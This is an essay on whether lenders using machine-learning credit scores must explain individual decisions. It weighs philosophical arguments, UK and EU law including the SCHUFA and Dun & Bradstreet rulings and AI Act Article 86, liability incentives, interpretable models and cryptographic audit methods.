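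Next they consider what people accept as an explanation from one another. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three levels of explanation for behaviour: a thing's physical make-up, how its parts work together, and its beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday night because she is saving for a house, that reason is all the explanation her friends need, and a description of her neurons would only confuse them. Zerilli and colleagues argue that the same is true of official decisions. A good explanation picks out the few reasons that mattered most, and it can do this for a model as well as for a person.

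Zerilli and colleagues object to the kind of rule that a House of Lords committee proposed in 2018. The committee thought it unacceptable to use an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions, even if this meant delaying the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues argue that this would keep better tools out of the fields that would benefit most, while the people already making decisions in those fields couldn't meet the standard themselves.

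This gives the lender only limited support, because Zerilli and colleagues believe that people should have some right to an explanation of automated decisions, and dispute only the form it should take. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli argues that an explanation like the reasons people ordinarily give will often be enough, provided it can track the system's behaviour, but accepts that some cases need a deeper one. On this account, the lender doesn't have to tell the applicant how the model works internally, but it still has to find out which facts lowered her score.

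In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bryson (2020) uses the example of a company audit to move attention away from the model. Auditors look for records, or perhaps witnesses, to show that people followed the right procedures, and never examine the employees' synapses. AI developers can easily keep such records, because they choose the algorithm and the training data, and decide how to test the model and when it is good enough to release. Bryson compares regulating AI to regulating cycling, which doesn't depend on a complete understanding of the physics of torque.

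She repeated the point in a talk covered by InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency* (2026). Audits under the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act check whether a company followed good practice, what it tested, and how it knew that a product was ready, but they won't examine each neuron in a network.

This is a good reply to the claim that opaque models make accountability impossible. Courts and voters have held banks and governments to account for centuries without reading the minds of the people in them. It is less satisfying for the applicant, because she wants to know why the lender refused her, whereas an auditor wants to know whether the lender ran its process properly. Bryson doesn't rule out an answer to her question, though, since testers can rerun even the most obscure system on altered data.

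Hill criticises the double-standard argument more directly in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, arguing that even if people and AI systems are equally opaque, they aren't equally safe. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble one another, so people know roughly how others go wrong. AI systems change quickly and learn from different data with different goals. A prejudiced loan officer will probably discriminate in familiar ways, but a model may discriminate, and conceal it, in new ones.

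Hill argues this from general considerations, without measurements of real models. Part of the paper concerns AI that might destroy humanity, which isn't a realistic worry about a credit model. But the point about unfamiliar errors applies to lending, and the problem is worse at scale because a flaw in the model can affect everyone who applies, while one officer's prejudice affects only that officer's customers. This is a good reason to examine models more closely than people, but it doesn't settle whether the lender should explain individual scores or test the results.

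### Justifying the decision instead of the mechanism

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues against any general principle that AI must be explainable, because the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. People don't expect each other to explain every decision, only those that call for an explanation, usually because they could harm someone. Refusing a loan calls for one, but many low-risk uses of AI do not, and a general principle would sacrifice their benefits without any gain.

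The "catch" in Robbins's title is a second argument. An explanation is meant to let a person accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the result, which requires already knowing which considerations are acceptable. But if the lender knows this for loans, Robbins argues, it can write those considerations into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning. Requiring AI to be explained would therefore make the AI redundant.

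A lender may be sure that income and existing debts are fair grounds for a decision and that ethnicity isn't, without knowing how to weigh £5,000 of card debt against ten years in the same job. Machine learning can estimate those weights from past loans. An explanation can then show whether the model also relied on something the lender would reject.

Robbins's argument gives the lender little support. Because a loan refusal requires an explanation, he concludes that opaque machine learning shouldn't make the decision at all. He requires reasons for the decision rather than from the machine, but for loans that requirement is just as strong.

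*Transparency As Design Publicity* offers the lender an easier route. It criticises explanations constructed after a black box has produced its output, because they simplify what the model does and may mislead the public. It proposes that organisations instead publish what a system is for, how they measure its success, and the evidence that it succeeds. The lender could say that its model exists to predict missed repayments, give its test results, and confirm that it scored the applicant the same way as everyone else. The paper presents this as a way to justify each individual decision as well as the model.

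Alex London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, argued in 2019 for judging AI systems by their measured success. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, summarises his argument. Doctors have often used treatments without a theory of why they worked, and nobody is perfect at explaining decisions, so it is odd to demand more of a diagnostic system. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have tests they didn't need. London applies this conclusion to fields where people don't know enough about the underlying causes.

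Other philosophers have tried to make this safer. According to Buijsman, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma require more than a good test score before they call a system reliable. A system that rated people's criminality from their faces might score well in a test but still not count as reliable, because experts know that faces don't indicate criminality. Maya Krishnan argues that an organisation can detect discrimination from the distribution of outcomes, without an explanation of the model. The lender, for example, could compare refusal rates for men and women with similar finances.

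Buijsman thinks these writers share an idea of fairness that John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. A criminal trial sometimes convicts an innocent person, but the procedure is just if it reaches the right verdict often enough. A verdict is justified if the court followed the procedure. By the same reasoning, the lender could justify the refusal by showing that its model is usually right and that it treated the applicant like everybody else.

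Buijsman's main reply is that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions when people make the final decision. In one experiment he describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Their accuracy was 55.5% without help and 53.9% with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they usually stuck to their own answer when the system disagreed. This reply is relevant when a loan officer reviews the score, but barely applies when a website refuses applicants automatically. His other reply, which applies in both cases, is that organisations normally use explanations to work out what to change after a mistake. A lender that doesn't know why its model went wrong may change the wrong thing.

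London's argument is also somewhat weaker for lenders than for hospitals. A hospital can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right. A lender finds out whether accepted customers repay, but never whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it knows least about its accuracy for the people who complain. A doctor and a patient also want the same thing from a diagnosis, whereas a lender sets its cut-off to suit its own profits and may refuse several good customers to avoid one who defaults. Accuracy can't justify that choice to the applicant, although the lender could defend it without explaining the model.

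### What explanations can cost the people who receive them

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who study technology law, argued in 2017 that a right to an explanation burdens the individual and may not help. Someone refused a loan has to ask for the explanation, understand it, find what is wrong with it, and then challenge a lender that has its own lawyers. A regulator could examine thousands of refusals at once without needing the applicants to do any of this.

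Lima and colleagues give the example of an applicant who learns that she lacks enough collateral but can't do much with the explanation because she has no way to get more. They also worry about the burden of proof, which victims of intentional discrimination carry under US employment law. An explanation that seems to help victims meet that burden may leave them responsible for a process that they neither control nor understand.

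Their more original claim is that explanations can shift blame away from the companies that design AI systems. This could happen in two ways:

- People may blame the system. On one philosophical account, to blame someone is to respond to the reasons behind their action, so a system that seems to give reasons may look like a suitable target. It may also seem more capable, or as if it acted on purpose.
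- People may blame the person affected. A counterfactual such as "with less card debt, you would have got the loan" suggests that she controlled the result, although she had no say in the model or the cut-off.

Companies could exploit both effects, because they choose which explanations people receive.

Lima and colleagues argue that explanations can lead people to blame an AI system more and its designers less, but they don't measure this effect. They cite other people's experiments and some of their own earlier work, including a finding that people blame AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blame human judges. These experiments show that people blame AI systems, but not that an explanation changes how much they blame the system or its designers. Lima and colleagues explicitly don't claim that explainability alone affects blame. Their argument is plausible, but someone still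 needs to test it by showing people the same decision with and without an explanation.

Lima and colleagues also want to keep explanations. They consider explainable systems necessary for responsible use, and prefer models that people can understand from the start over explanations that a tool adds afterwards. They suggest testing explanations on the people who will receive them, partly to check that the explanations don't lead anyone to think the system is responsible.

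Whom an applicant blames for a refusal probably depends a good deal on how the explanation is worded and who sends it. A chatbot that writes "I declined your application because of your card debt" invites the applicant to blame the chatbot or herself. A letter in which the head of credit says "we decided to refuse applicants who score below 600, and your card debt brought you below it" contains much the same information about the model, but makes it clear that the lender decided. The risk of misplaced blame is therefore a good reason to make the lender deliver the explanation, rather than to withhold it.

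### How the law assigns responsibility

In the talk that InfoQ covered, Bryson argued that liability belongs to the company as a whole, not to individual programmers, although a programmer who sees a problem may have a moral duty to report it. A company that builds someone else's AI into its product needs a contract that lets it recover the cost of any damage from the supplier. She compared this to the car industry, where customers sue the manufacturer, which then tries to recover its losses from whoever made the faulty part, if the contract allows it and the supplier is still solvent.

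Courts and legislators have several ways to make an organisation pay, and they differ in how much a claimant has to prove:

- In an ordinary negligence claim, the applicant must show that the defendant owed her a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her loss. This is hard if the evidence is inside a model that she can't examine.
- Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm even if it was careful. The claimant still has to show that the harm occurred and what caused it, and often that a product was defective.
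- Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. It could cover a loan officer who misused the score. It doesn't fit the model itself, which can't commit a legal wrong for the lender to answer for.

In 2018, Bryson proposed that organisations that develop software should be liable unless they prove they took proper care, a standard between negligence and strict liability. UK data protection law already has a rule of this kind. If an organisation breaks that law and someone suffers damage, it must pay compensation unless it proves that it was in no way responsible.

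Strict liability doesn't depend on blame, so it can apply even if, as some philosophers object, nobody deserves blame for an error that nobody could foresee. But it covers fewer cases than its supporters might like. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, as Bryson noted in her talk, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial loss. It wouldn't compensate someone who was refused a loan, even if it applied in the UK.

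The company pays any fine or damages, so the managers who chose the model may not be affected. UK financial regulation therefore also makes named individuals answerable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, regulators approve the people in the most senior posts, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If a firm breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulator can fine the manager personally, but only if it shows that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, which would have been closer to Bryson's proposal, but it dropped the plan in 2016.

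The regime fits the view that people must answer for decisions whether or not the system can explain them. A head of credit can't escape accountability by blaming the model, because they are judged on what they did about it. It is less clear how much a manager has to understand about a model for their steps to count as reasonable. The Financial Conduct Authority has preferred to rely on its existing rules rather than write new ones for AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the financial regulators for waiting to see what happens. It asked the Authority for guidance by the end of the year, including on what the Authority expects of senior managers when AI harms customers.

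Schmitz and Bryson also argue that naming the people responsible isn't enough. They call an arrangement in which responsibility is lost between an institution and its AI system an "ethics sink", and they argue that ethics sinks result from design decisions and so can be avoided. They say an institution should keep clear lines of human accountability and make sure that staff who work with an AI system can verify that it is functioning correctly. Their paper is about public bodies, but a lender that followed the same advice would have to give the head of credit a way to check the model as well as responsibility for it.

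### Liability deters only if someone discovers the errors

Bryson's argument about deterrence assumes that a careless organisation will pay for the harm it causes. An invented example shows how much the argument depends on this assumption. A lender makes 10,000 decisions a year, of which 2% are wrong, and each wrong decision costs the applicant £500. The 200 errors do £100,000 of harm. The lender could halve the errors by spending £30,000 on testing.

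| | Every victim claims | One victim in five claims |
|---|---|---|
| Liability without testing | £100,000 | £20,000 |
| Liability with testing | £50,000 | £10,000 |
| Saving from testing | £50,000 | £10,000 |
| Cost of testing | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Net effect on the lender | £20,000 better off | £20,000 worse off |

If every victim claims, testing pays for itself, so even a lender that cares only about its own costs will test, whether or not its model is explainable. Its engineers then have to work out how to reduce the errors. If only one victim in five notices the error and claims, the same lender will not test. Testing would still spare applicants £50,000 of harm at a cost of £30,000, but most of that benefit would go to people who would never have claimed.

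With these figures, testing pays only if more than 60% of the victims claim. Courts could make up for missing claims by awarding each claimant more than the harm done. Forty claims at £2,500 each would add up to the full £100,000, but English courts rarely award damages on that basis. A regulator could get a similar result with fines, as long as it found the errors itself. The lender already has some reason to test, because it forgoes interest payments whenever it turns away a good customer, but that loss may be much smaller than the harm to the customer.

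One in five may even be optimistic for loan refusals. A lender that wrongly approves a loan finds out when the borrower stops paying. After a wrong refusal, the applicant borrows elsewhere at a higher rate or goes without, and neither she nor the lender learns that she would have repaid.

Resting accountability on the lender therefore works only if someone can reliably discover its errors. An auditor could use Krishnan's comparison of outcomes to find out whether the lender refuses too many women, without waiting for anyone to complain. The comparison would probably miss an error that affects a single applicant, such as a stranger's unpaid debt on her credit file. She could spot that mistake at once, but only if the lender told her the debt had counted against her.

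## The case that accountability needs an explanation of how the system decided

A lender may refuse an applicant because of a mistake in the data, such as a stranger's debt on their credit file. In other refusals, every fact the lender holds about the applicant is right, and any problem lies in what the model does with those facts. People who think an accountable lender must be able to explain the score mostly have this second kind of refusal in mind.

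### Two refusals with the same score

Suppose the applicant scores 560 and the lender's pass mark is 600. The model may have taken off 70 points for somebody else's default, which a credit agency recorded against her name. Or all her records may be correct, and the model may have taken off 50 points because of her postcode.

| | Mistaken default | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Her score | 560 | 560 |
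| Points lost | 70 | 50 |
| Score without the loss | 630 | 610 |
| What she sees in a copy of her data | A default she doesn't recognise | Her own address, correctly spelled |
| What reveals the problem | Checking the record | Learning how the model treats postcodes |
| What would get her the loan | Correcting the record and rerunning the model | Changing the model, or making an exception |

If the problem is a default recorded by mistake, naming a responsible person can be enough. The lender gives her a copy of her data and the name of its head of credit, who can have the record corrected and run the model again. The new score is 630 and she gets the loan. Nobody has to know why a default lowers the score by 70 points, or how the rest of the model works.

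Suppose the same head of credit reviews the postcode case. They check every record, find them all correct, rerun the model and get 560 again. In good faith, they write to the applicant to confirm the refusal. To find the missing 50 points, they would need to know how the model uses postcodes. They could learn this from the model's weights or by running the model on the applicant's details with a different address, but nobody would try the second without already suspecting the postcode.

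Finding the 50-point deduction doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. People in her area may miss more repayments. The postcode may also be acting as a proxy for ethnicity, or penalising her for her neighbours' debts. On Bovens's definition, an accountable actor has to justify its conduct, and the lender can't justify the deduction, or decide to drop it, without knowing about it.

German federal law already forbids lenders to rely on a score calculated only from address data, as the EU's Court of Justice explained in its SCHUFA judgment (CJEU, 2023). If a score uses address data alongside other facts, the person must be told beforehand. A German applicant would therefore know that her address was used, but not that it lowered her score by 50 points and lost her the loan.

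Neither version explains why the pass mark was 600. She would have got the loan both times if it had been 550, and the lender, not the model, chose the mark.

### Rules that people can act on and contest

The best-known philosophical argument for a right to an explanation, in Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2021), starts from an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. This is a person's ability to present her interests and values to the people who make decisions about her, and to adapt her behaviour to the rules they apply. The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to computers.

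Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to an explanation. On her account, a right limits what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. People have such a right when it is necessary to protect an important and widely shared interest from a standing threat, and when the burden of protecting it is tolerable. The interest here is informed self-advocacy, which matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. Opaque decisions threaten it because people can't follow or dispute a rule they can't discover.

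People have an interest in knowing how a system decides before it makes a decision as well as after. A credit applicant who knows that card debt lowers her score can pay some of it off before she applies. If she knows that her postcode lowers it, she can't easily change that, but she can object that an address is a poor reason to refuse her. Knowing only who heads the lender's credit department wouldn't help her do either.

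Vredenburgh asks for two kinds of explanation. A causal explanation covers how a rule and the facts produced the result, such as "your postcode lowered your score by 50 points, which brought you below 600". A normative explanation covers why the institution is entitled to have that rule. Many lenders would find the normative explanation harder to give. The model learned the 50-point deduction from past loans and nobody at the lender chose it, so the lender has to work out afterwards whether it can defend it.

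It's debatable whether a lender is the kind of institution she has in mind. An applicant who dislikes this website's rules can try another lender. But lenders buy their data from the same few credit agencies, and someone who needs a mortgage can't avoid being scored. Stanford HAI's interview with her, *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020), also opens with the example of credit. Her argument seems strong for credit scoring as a system but weaker for one small lender among dozens.

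According to MINT's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues more generally that the public must be able to know about and challenge governing power, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. On this view, even people who never apply for a loan need to understand the rules.

Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reply in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They distinguish several rights the phrase might mean, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, and reject the most popular versions. They still see some value in explanations. According to MINT's summary, *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, they object that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly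 targeted.

The mistaken default supports the claim that an explanation is unnecessary, since the applicant needed only a copy of the data and a second run of the model. The postcode is harder to square with that claim. A critic of the right to an explanation could answer that a regulator should decide once, for everybody, whether lenders may use postcodes, and that this would protect applicants better than leaving each of them to discover the deduction alone. That is probably true of postcodes, which regulators know to look for, but a model can use hundreds of inputs, and no regulator will have considered all of them. The regulator's decision also wouldn't help the applicant work out what to change before she applies again.

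### A loan officer who disagrees with the score

Vredenburgh is concerned with the person affected by a decision, but another argument starts with the person who makes it. If the lender's website passes the score to a loan officer, the lender may say that the officer decided and can answer for the result. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that an officer often can't answer for it without an explanation of the system's recommendation.

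*From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* (2022) starts from responsibility gaps, which are harms for which nobody seems to be to blame. It argues that to close such a gap, an organisation often needs a human who is directly responsible for the particular decision. But moral responsibility has an epistemic condition, roughly that people must be able to know what they are doing. An officer who sees only "560, refuse" doesn't know enough about the refusal to be responsible for it.

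Their test case is a disagreement between the human and the system. Suppose the officer has read the applicant's payslips and expects her to repay, but the system recommends a refusal. Either choice is a gamble for the officer. If they follow the recommendation, they refuse the applicant for reasons they don't know. If they overrule it, they may be ignoring something important that the system detected and they missed.

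If the officer knows the system's reasons, they can check them. When a default lowered the score, they can phone the applicant and may learn that the debt isn't hers. They can also consider whether a postcode that lowered the score adds any relevant information to her payslips. This is why Schmidt and colleagues prefer explanations that give reasons, meaning considerations for or against a decision, to a technical account of the model. A 50-point deduction for a postcode is only a correlation until someone can explain why living there should bear on repaying a loan. Schmidt and colleagues treat it as an open question how far AI systems can supply such reasons.

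Alex London's point that doctors often use treatments they can't explain is a decent objection here too. If the lender's records show that its officers are right less often than the model, an officer might reasonably defer to the model every time.

But a good record justifies a policy of deferring to the model, and the manager who adopted that policy should answer for it. The officer is then only passing on the result, so the lender can't also present the officer as the person who decided. An overall success rate also doesn't help anyone tell whether the model got this applicant wrong. The system's reasons might, provided they are the considerations that really produced the score, which explanation tools can get wrong.

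The argument doesn't apply to the original refusal, in which no officer took part. Schmidt and colleagues also say only that a human in this position is "often" needed. But their argument does mean that a lender can't avoid the demand for explanations by placing an employee between the model and the applicant, because the employee will need explanations too.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that trying to explain black box models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do great harm. She argues that organisations should instead use models that are interpretable from the start, so that people can follow how they work.

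She argues that if an explanation matched the black box for every applicant, it would itself be an accurate model that people could read, and nobody would need the black box. A simplified explanation must therefore be wrong for some applicants, and the lender may not know which ones. An interpretable scorecard can be read directly, without an approximation. The head of credit can see the line "postcode group D: minus 50" and argue about it before the lender has scored anyone.

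Rudin gives an example from criminal justice. Courts in the US have used COMPAS, a commercial tool that can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Rudin and her colleagues produced a short list of rules that was about as accurate. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone who reads the list can see that it treats young men differently from young women, and plenty of people would object to that.

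Readable models also address part of Robbins's "catch", the argument that a lender who already knows which considerations are acceptable could write an ordinary program instead. A readable model can still learn from past loans how much each consideration should count, and the lender can then read the weights and remove any it can't defend.

Rudin has turned the argument into a proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. She and her co-authors restate the rule in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) and expect that it would leave very few black boxes, if any, in high-stakes use.

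That expectation depends on how much accuracy interpretable models give up. For the sort of data that lenders keep in tables, such as income, debts and past payments, the measured loss is nothing like the 20 percentage points that the ICO's citizens' juries had to assume:

- In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO challenged researchers to build and explain black-box models of which homeowners would repay a line of credit. Rudin's team submitted a model that people could read throughout, and found it about as accurate as the black boxes they tried.
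- Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of interpretable model with seven common alternatives on 20 sets of tabular data, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their interpretable models draw a separate curve for each input and add up the results, so a reader can look up what any income or postcode is worth.
- A less favourable result comes from a 2015 comparison by Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues of 41 methods on eight credit datasets. Several complex methods predicted defaults better than logistic regression, the fairly readable method that was then standard in the industry.

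An old-fashioned scorecard may well be less accurate than an opaque model, while a modern interpretable model probably loses little accuracy. Even a small loss affects people. If a lender makes 10,000 decisions a year, losing half a percentage point of accuracy means 50 more wrong decisions. The lender has to weigh those against the errors it will find only because its staff can read the model, and nobody knows in advance how many there will be.

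Rudin's rule also has a practical weakness. In practice, a lender can't prove that no good interpretable model exists, only that its own engineers failed to find one, and engineers who prefer the black box may not try very hard. "Similar" accuracy also needs a definition. A more workable rule would require the lender to build the best interpretable model it can and publish the difference in accuracy between that model and the black box.

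The evidence mostly concerns tables of data. It doesn't show that anyone could build an equally good readable model to interpret a photograph or a covering letter. But the lender in this example would have trouble arguing that its credit model had to be opaque to be accurate.

### What the EU's Court of Justice requires

Two women who failed credit checks have since taken the argument to the EU's highest court. In the SCHUFA case, one of them, known as OQ, asked the credit agency about the information behind her refusal. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it wouldn't say which facts it had counted or how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint.

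If the Court had accepted that position, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't have owed her one because, in its view, it hadn't made a decision. The lender might have owed her one, but the Court observed that a lender in this position generally doesn't have the information. By treating the score itself as a decision, the Court put the duty to explain on the company that knew the weights. The ruling was the Court's first interpretation of the GDPR's article on automated decisions, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

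The judgment left open how much such a company has to explain. The CJEU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract after an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company.

Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford the €10. An Austrian court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR by not explaining the logic, but the company sent her nothing more. When she tried to have the ruling enforced, a court in Vienna asked an expert what the company should hand over. The expert listed the data, the mathematical formula, the value given to CK on each factor, and the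 ranges within which different people get the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had produced under the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check all this.

The CJEU found that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result, though it didn't adopt the expert's list. For the EU, this largely settles whether the right survived the drafting of the regulation. The right is mainly meant to let people give their view of a decision and contest it, which they can't properly do without understanding the reasons. Vredenburgh makes a similar argument.

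A company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, even if the model is complicated. The company doesn't necessarily have to disclose the whole algorithm, and sending her a formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because most people couldn't understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, and the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), repeats this.

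The Court also distinguished the rights that address the two problems in the loan example. One part of the GDPR's article on access gives a person the right to check that her data are correct, which is enough to deal with the mistaken default. Dealing with the postcode requires the right to have the logic explained, which comes from another part of the article.

A lender that followed the suggestion about changes in the data could try to conceal its use of postcodes by choosing a convenient change to describe. Suppose card debt had also lowered the applicant's score by 45 points. The lender could truthfully tell her that without the debt she would have scored 605 and got the loan. She might pay off the card and never hear about the postcode. That explanation would probably fall short of the Court's standard, since she still wouldn't know which of her data the lender had used.

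Like the SCHUFA ruling, this one doesn't bind UK courts, but the UK GDPR contains the same phrase about the logic involved.

In both cases the Court placed the duty on a company, and no judge has suggested that the model itself should provide the explanation. If the Court applied the SCHUFA reasoning to the loan case, the applicant might be owed two explanations. The vendor would have to explain how it arrived at a score of 560, at least if it counted as a controller and the lender relied heavily on the score. The lender would have to explain why it refuses people who score below 600.

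### Article 86 of the AI Act

EU legislators have added a second right in Article 86 of the AI Act, which RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces. It applies when a "deployer", the organisation that uses the AI system, bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for an explanation, which must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness.

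Article 86 applies even if a human made the decision, so a lender couldn't avoid it by giving the final say to a loan officer. In that respect it goes further than the GDPR right, but it may require the lender to explain less about the model. The lender might say only that it used a credit score and that her score was too low, which describes the system's role correctly but leaves out the postcode.

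The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, goes further in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), insisting that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, is less hopeful and expects Article 86 to remain secondary to the GDPR right. The Act gives this view some support, because Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

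Going by the Act's text, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, although many of the rules around it have not. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, as the law firm COBALT notes, postponed a large part of the Act. For credit scoring and the other listed uses, the rules on classifying high-risk systems and the main duties of the organisations that make and use them now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 wasn't postponed. It is in a separate chapter, under the heading of remedies, as AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* shows. The exceptions listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* don't include that chapter, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies.

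A refused applicant may get little from the Article 86 right yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that defines them doesn't apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts organisations using high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the high-risk rules start, unless someone significantly changes the design afterwards. Public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030, but private lenders keep it. Read literally, the exemption would let a lender that already uses its credit model refuse Article 86 requests for as long as no one significantly changes the design. No court seems to have ruled on this. Until one does, an applicant in the EU is better off relying on the GDPR and the judgment in CK's case.

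### Gaming and trade secrets

Lenders have two standard objections to explaining their scores. One is that applicants will game the system. If people learn that living in one district lowers a score by 50 points, some will apply from a sister's address in another district, though they'll be no more likely to repay.

How serious a problem gaming is depends on what the explanation reveals. An applicant who learns that card debt counts against her can improve her score by paying it off, which also makes her a better risk. One who learns that a default counted against her can do little except repay it or prove that it isn't hers. The easiest facts to game are those an applicant can change without affecting her ability to repay, such as the address on a form. A lender that fears applicants will fake these facts should check them or consider whether they belong in the model.

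Credit scoring has also worked with a good deal of openness. FICO tells the public that payment history makes up about 35% of its score and amounts owed about 30%. Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and they have coped with the requirement. The case for withholding details is much stronger in fraud detection, as the ICO acknowledges in its guide, because fraudsters don't intend to improve their behaviour. The AI Act excludes systems that detect financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit.

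The other objection is that a model's weights are valuable and that a competitor who collected enough explanations could reconstruct part of the model. The CJEU accepted that trade secrets deserve protection but not that a company can decide for itself what to withhold. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a secret, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores that the expert wanted. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

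This is a sensible compromise, but it disadvantages the applicant. A judge may learn exactly why the company refused her while she learns only part of the reason. She then depends on the judge to notice what she would have disputed, and a judge has no particular reason to know that her street differs greatly from the rest of its postcode.

Secrecy is a weaker excuse for a lender that buys its model. The vendor may have a secret to protect, but the lender chose to sign a contract that left it unable to explain why it refused applicants. It could have asked for the model's weights in confidence, or at least for permission to rerun the model on altered data, and bought from another vendor if this one said no.

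Enforcing the right can also take years. The Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had to give CK an explanation, and that ruling was final. CK was still trying to get one when the Court of Justice decided in February 2025 what the explanation should contain.

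## The case for records, tests and audits in place of model explanations

The expert in Vienna wanted CK to be able to check Dun & Bradstreet's explanation against other people's scores. Some lawyers and computer scientists would base accountability mainly on this kind of checking. They think the lender is responsible for the refusal and must hold evidence that an outsider can test, but that the evidence needn't explain the model's inner workings.

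*Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for checking AI systems against human rights, distinguishes answerability from auditability. Answerability concerns who must answer for an outcome. Auditability concerns how others hold those people to account, which requires evidence that they acted responsibly and that the outcome is justifiable. A lender that only names its head of credit as the person responsible for a decision has provided answerability but not auditability.

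### Proving that the lender kept to its rule

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues doubt that publishing a system's source code would achieve much. A machine learning system's code shows how it learned, but not the rule it learned. Even if a lender published the rule, an applicant couldn't be sure the lender had used it on her. Kroll and colleagues want organisations to prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they applied an announced set of rules consistently in every case. A lender can use two tools from cryptography to prove this without revealing its model.

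A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The lender takes the file that contains its model and pass mark, adds a secret key, and runs both through a mathematical function that returns a short string of characters, which it publishes. Nobody can work out the model from the string, and the lender can't find a different model that would produce the same string. If the lender later reveals the file and the key, anybody can rerun the function and check that the strings match.

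The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a classroom example, Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Ben hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks Anna whether he did. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and she would get 20 answers right in a row about once in a million attempts. Ben becomes convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which colour either ball is. A lender would need much harder mathematics to prove something about a calculation, but the principle is the same.

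The loan case would go like this:

1. Before taking applications, the lender publishes commitment A, to its model and pass mark, somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
2. The applicant applies, the model gives her 560, and the lender refuses her.
3. The lender issues commitment B, to the data it used about her, and commitment C, to the result.
4. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the model in A, applied to the data in B, gives the result in C. She can have someone check the proof without seeing the model.
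5. If she takes the lender to court, the judge can order it to open the commitments and compare the contents with what it published.

This rules out some serious abuses. The lender can't refuse her arbitrarily and blame the model, use a harsher model on her than on everyone else, or switch to a more acceptable one when a regulator visits. Kroll and colleagues mention a real case of such a switch, in which US voting machines ran updated software instead of the version officials had certified.

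Their main example is the US lottery that awards about 50,000 visas a year to people from underrepresented countries. Some people suspect that the US government picks the winners, who may then face reprisals at home as supposed collaborators, so proof that they were chosen at random would be valuable. But the lottery suits the method unusually well, because Congress wrote the rule and the suspicion is about whether officials follow it. In the loan case, the applicant may object to the rule itself.

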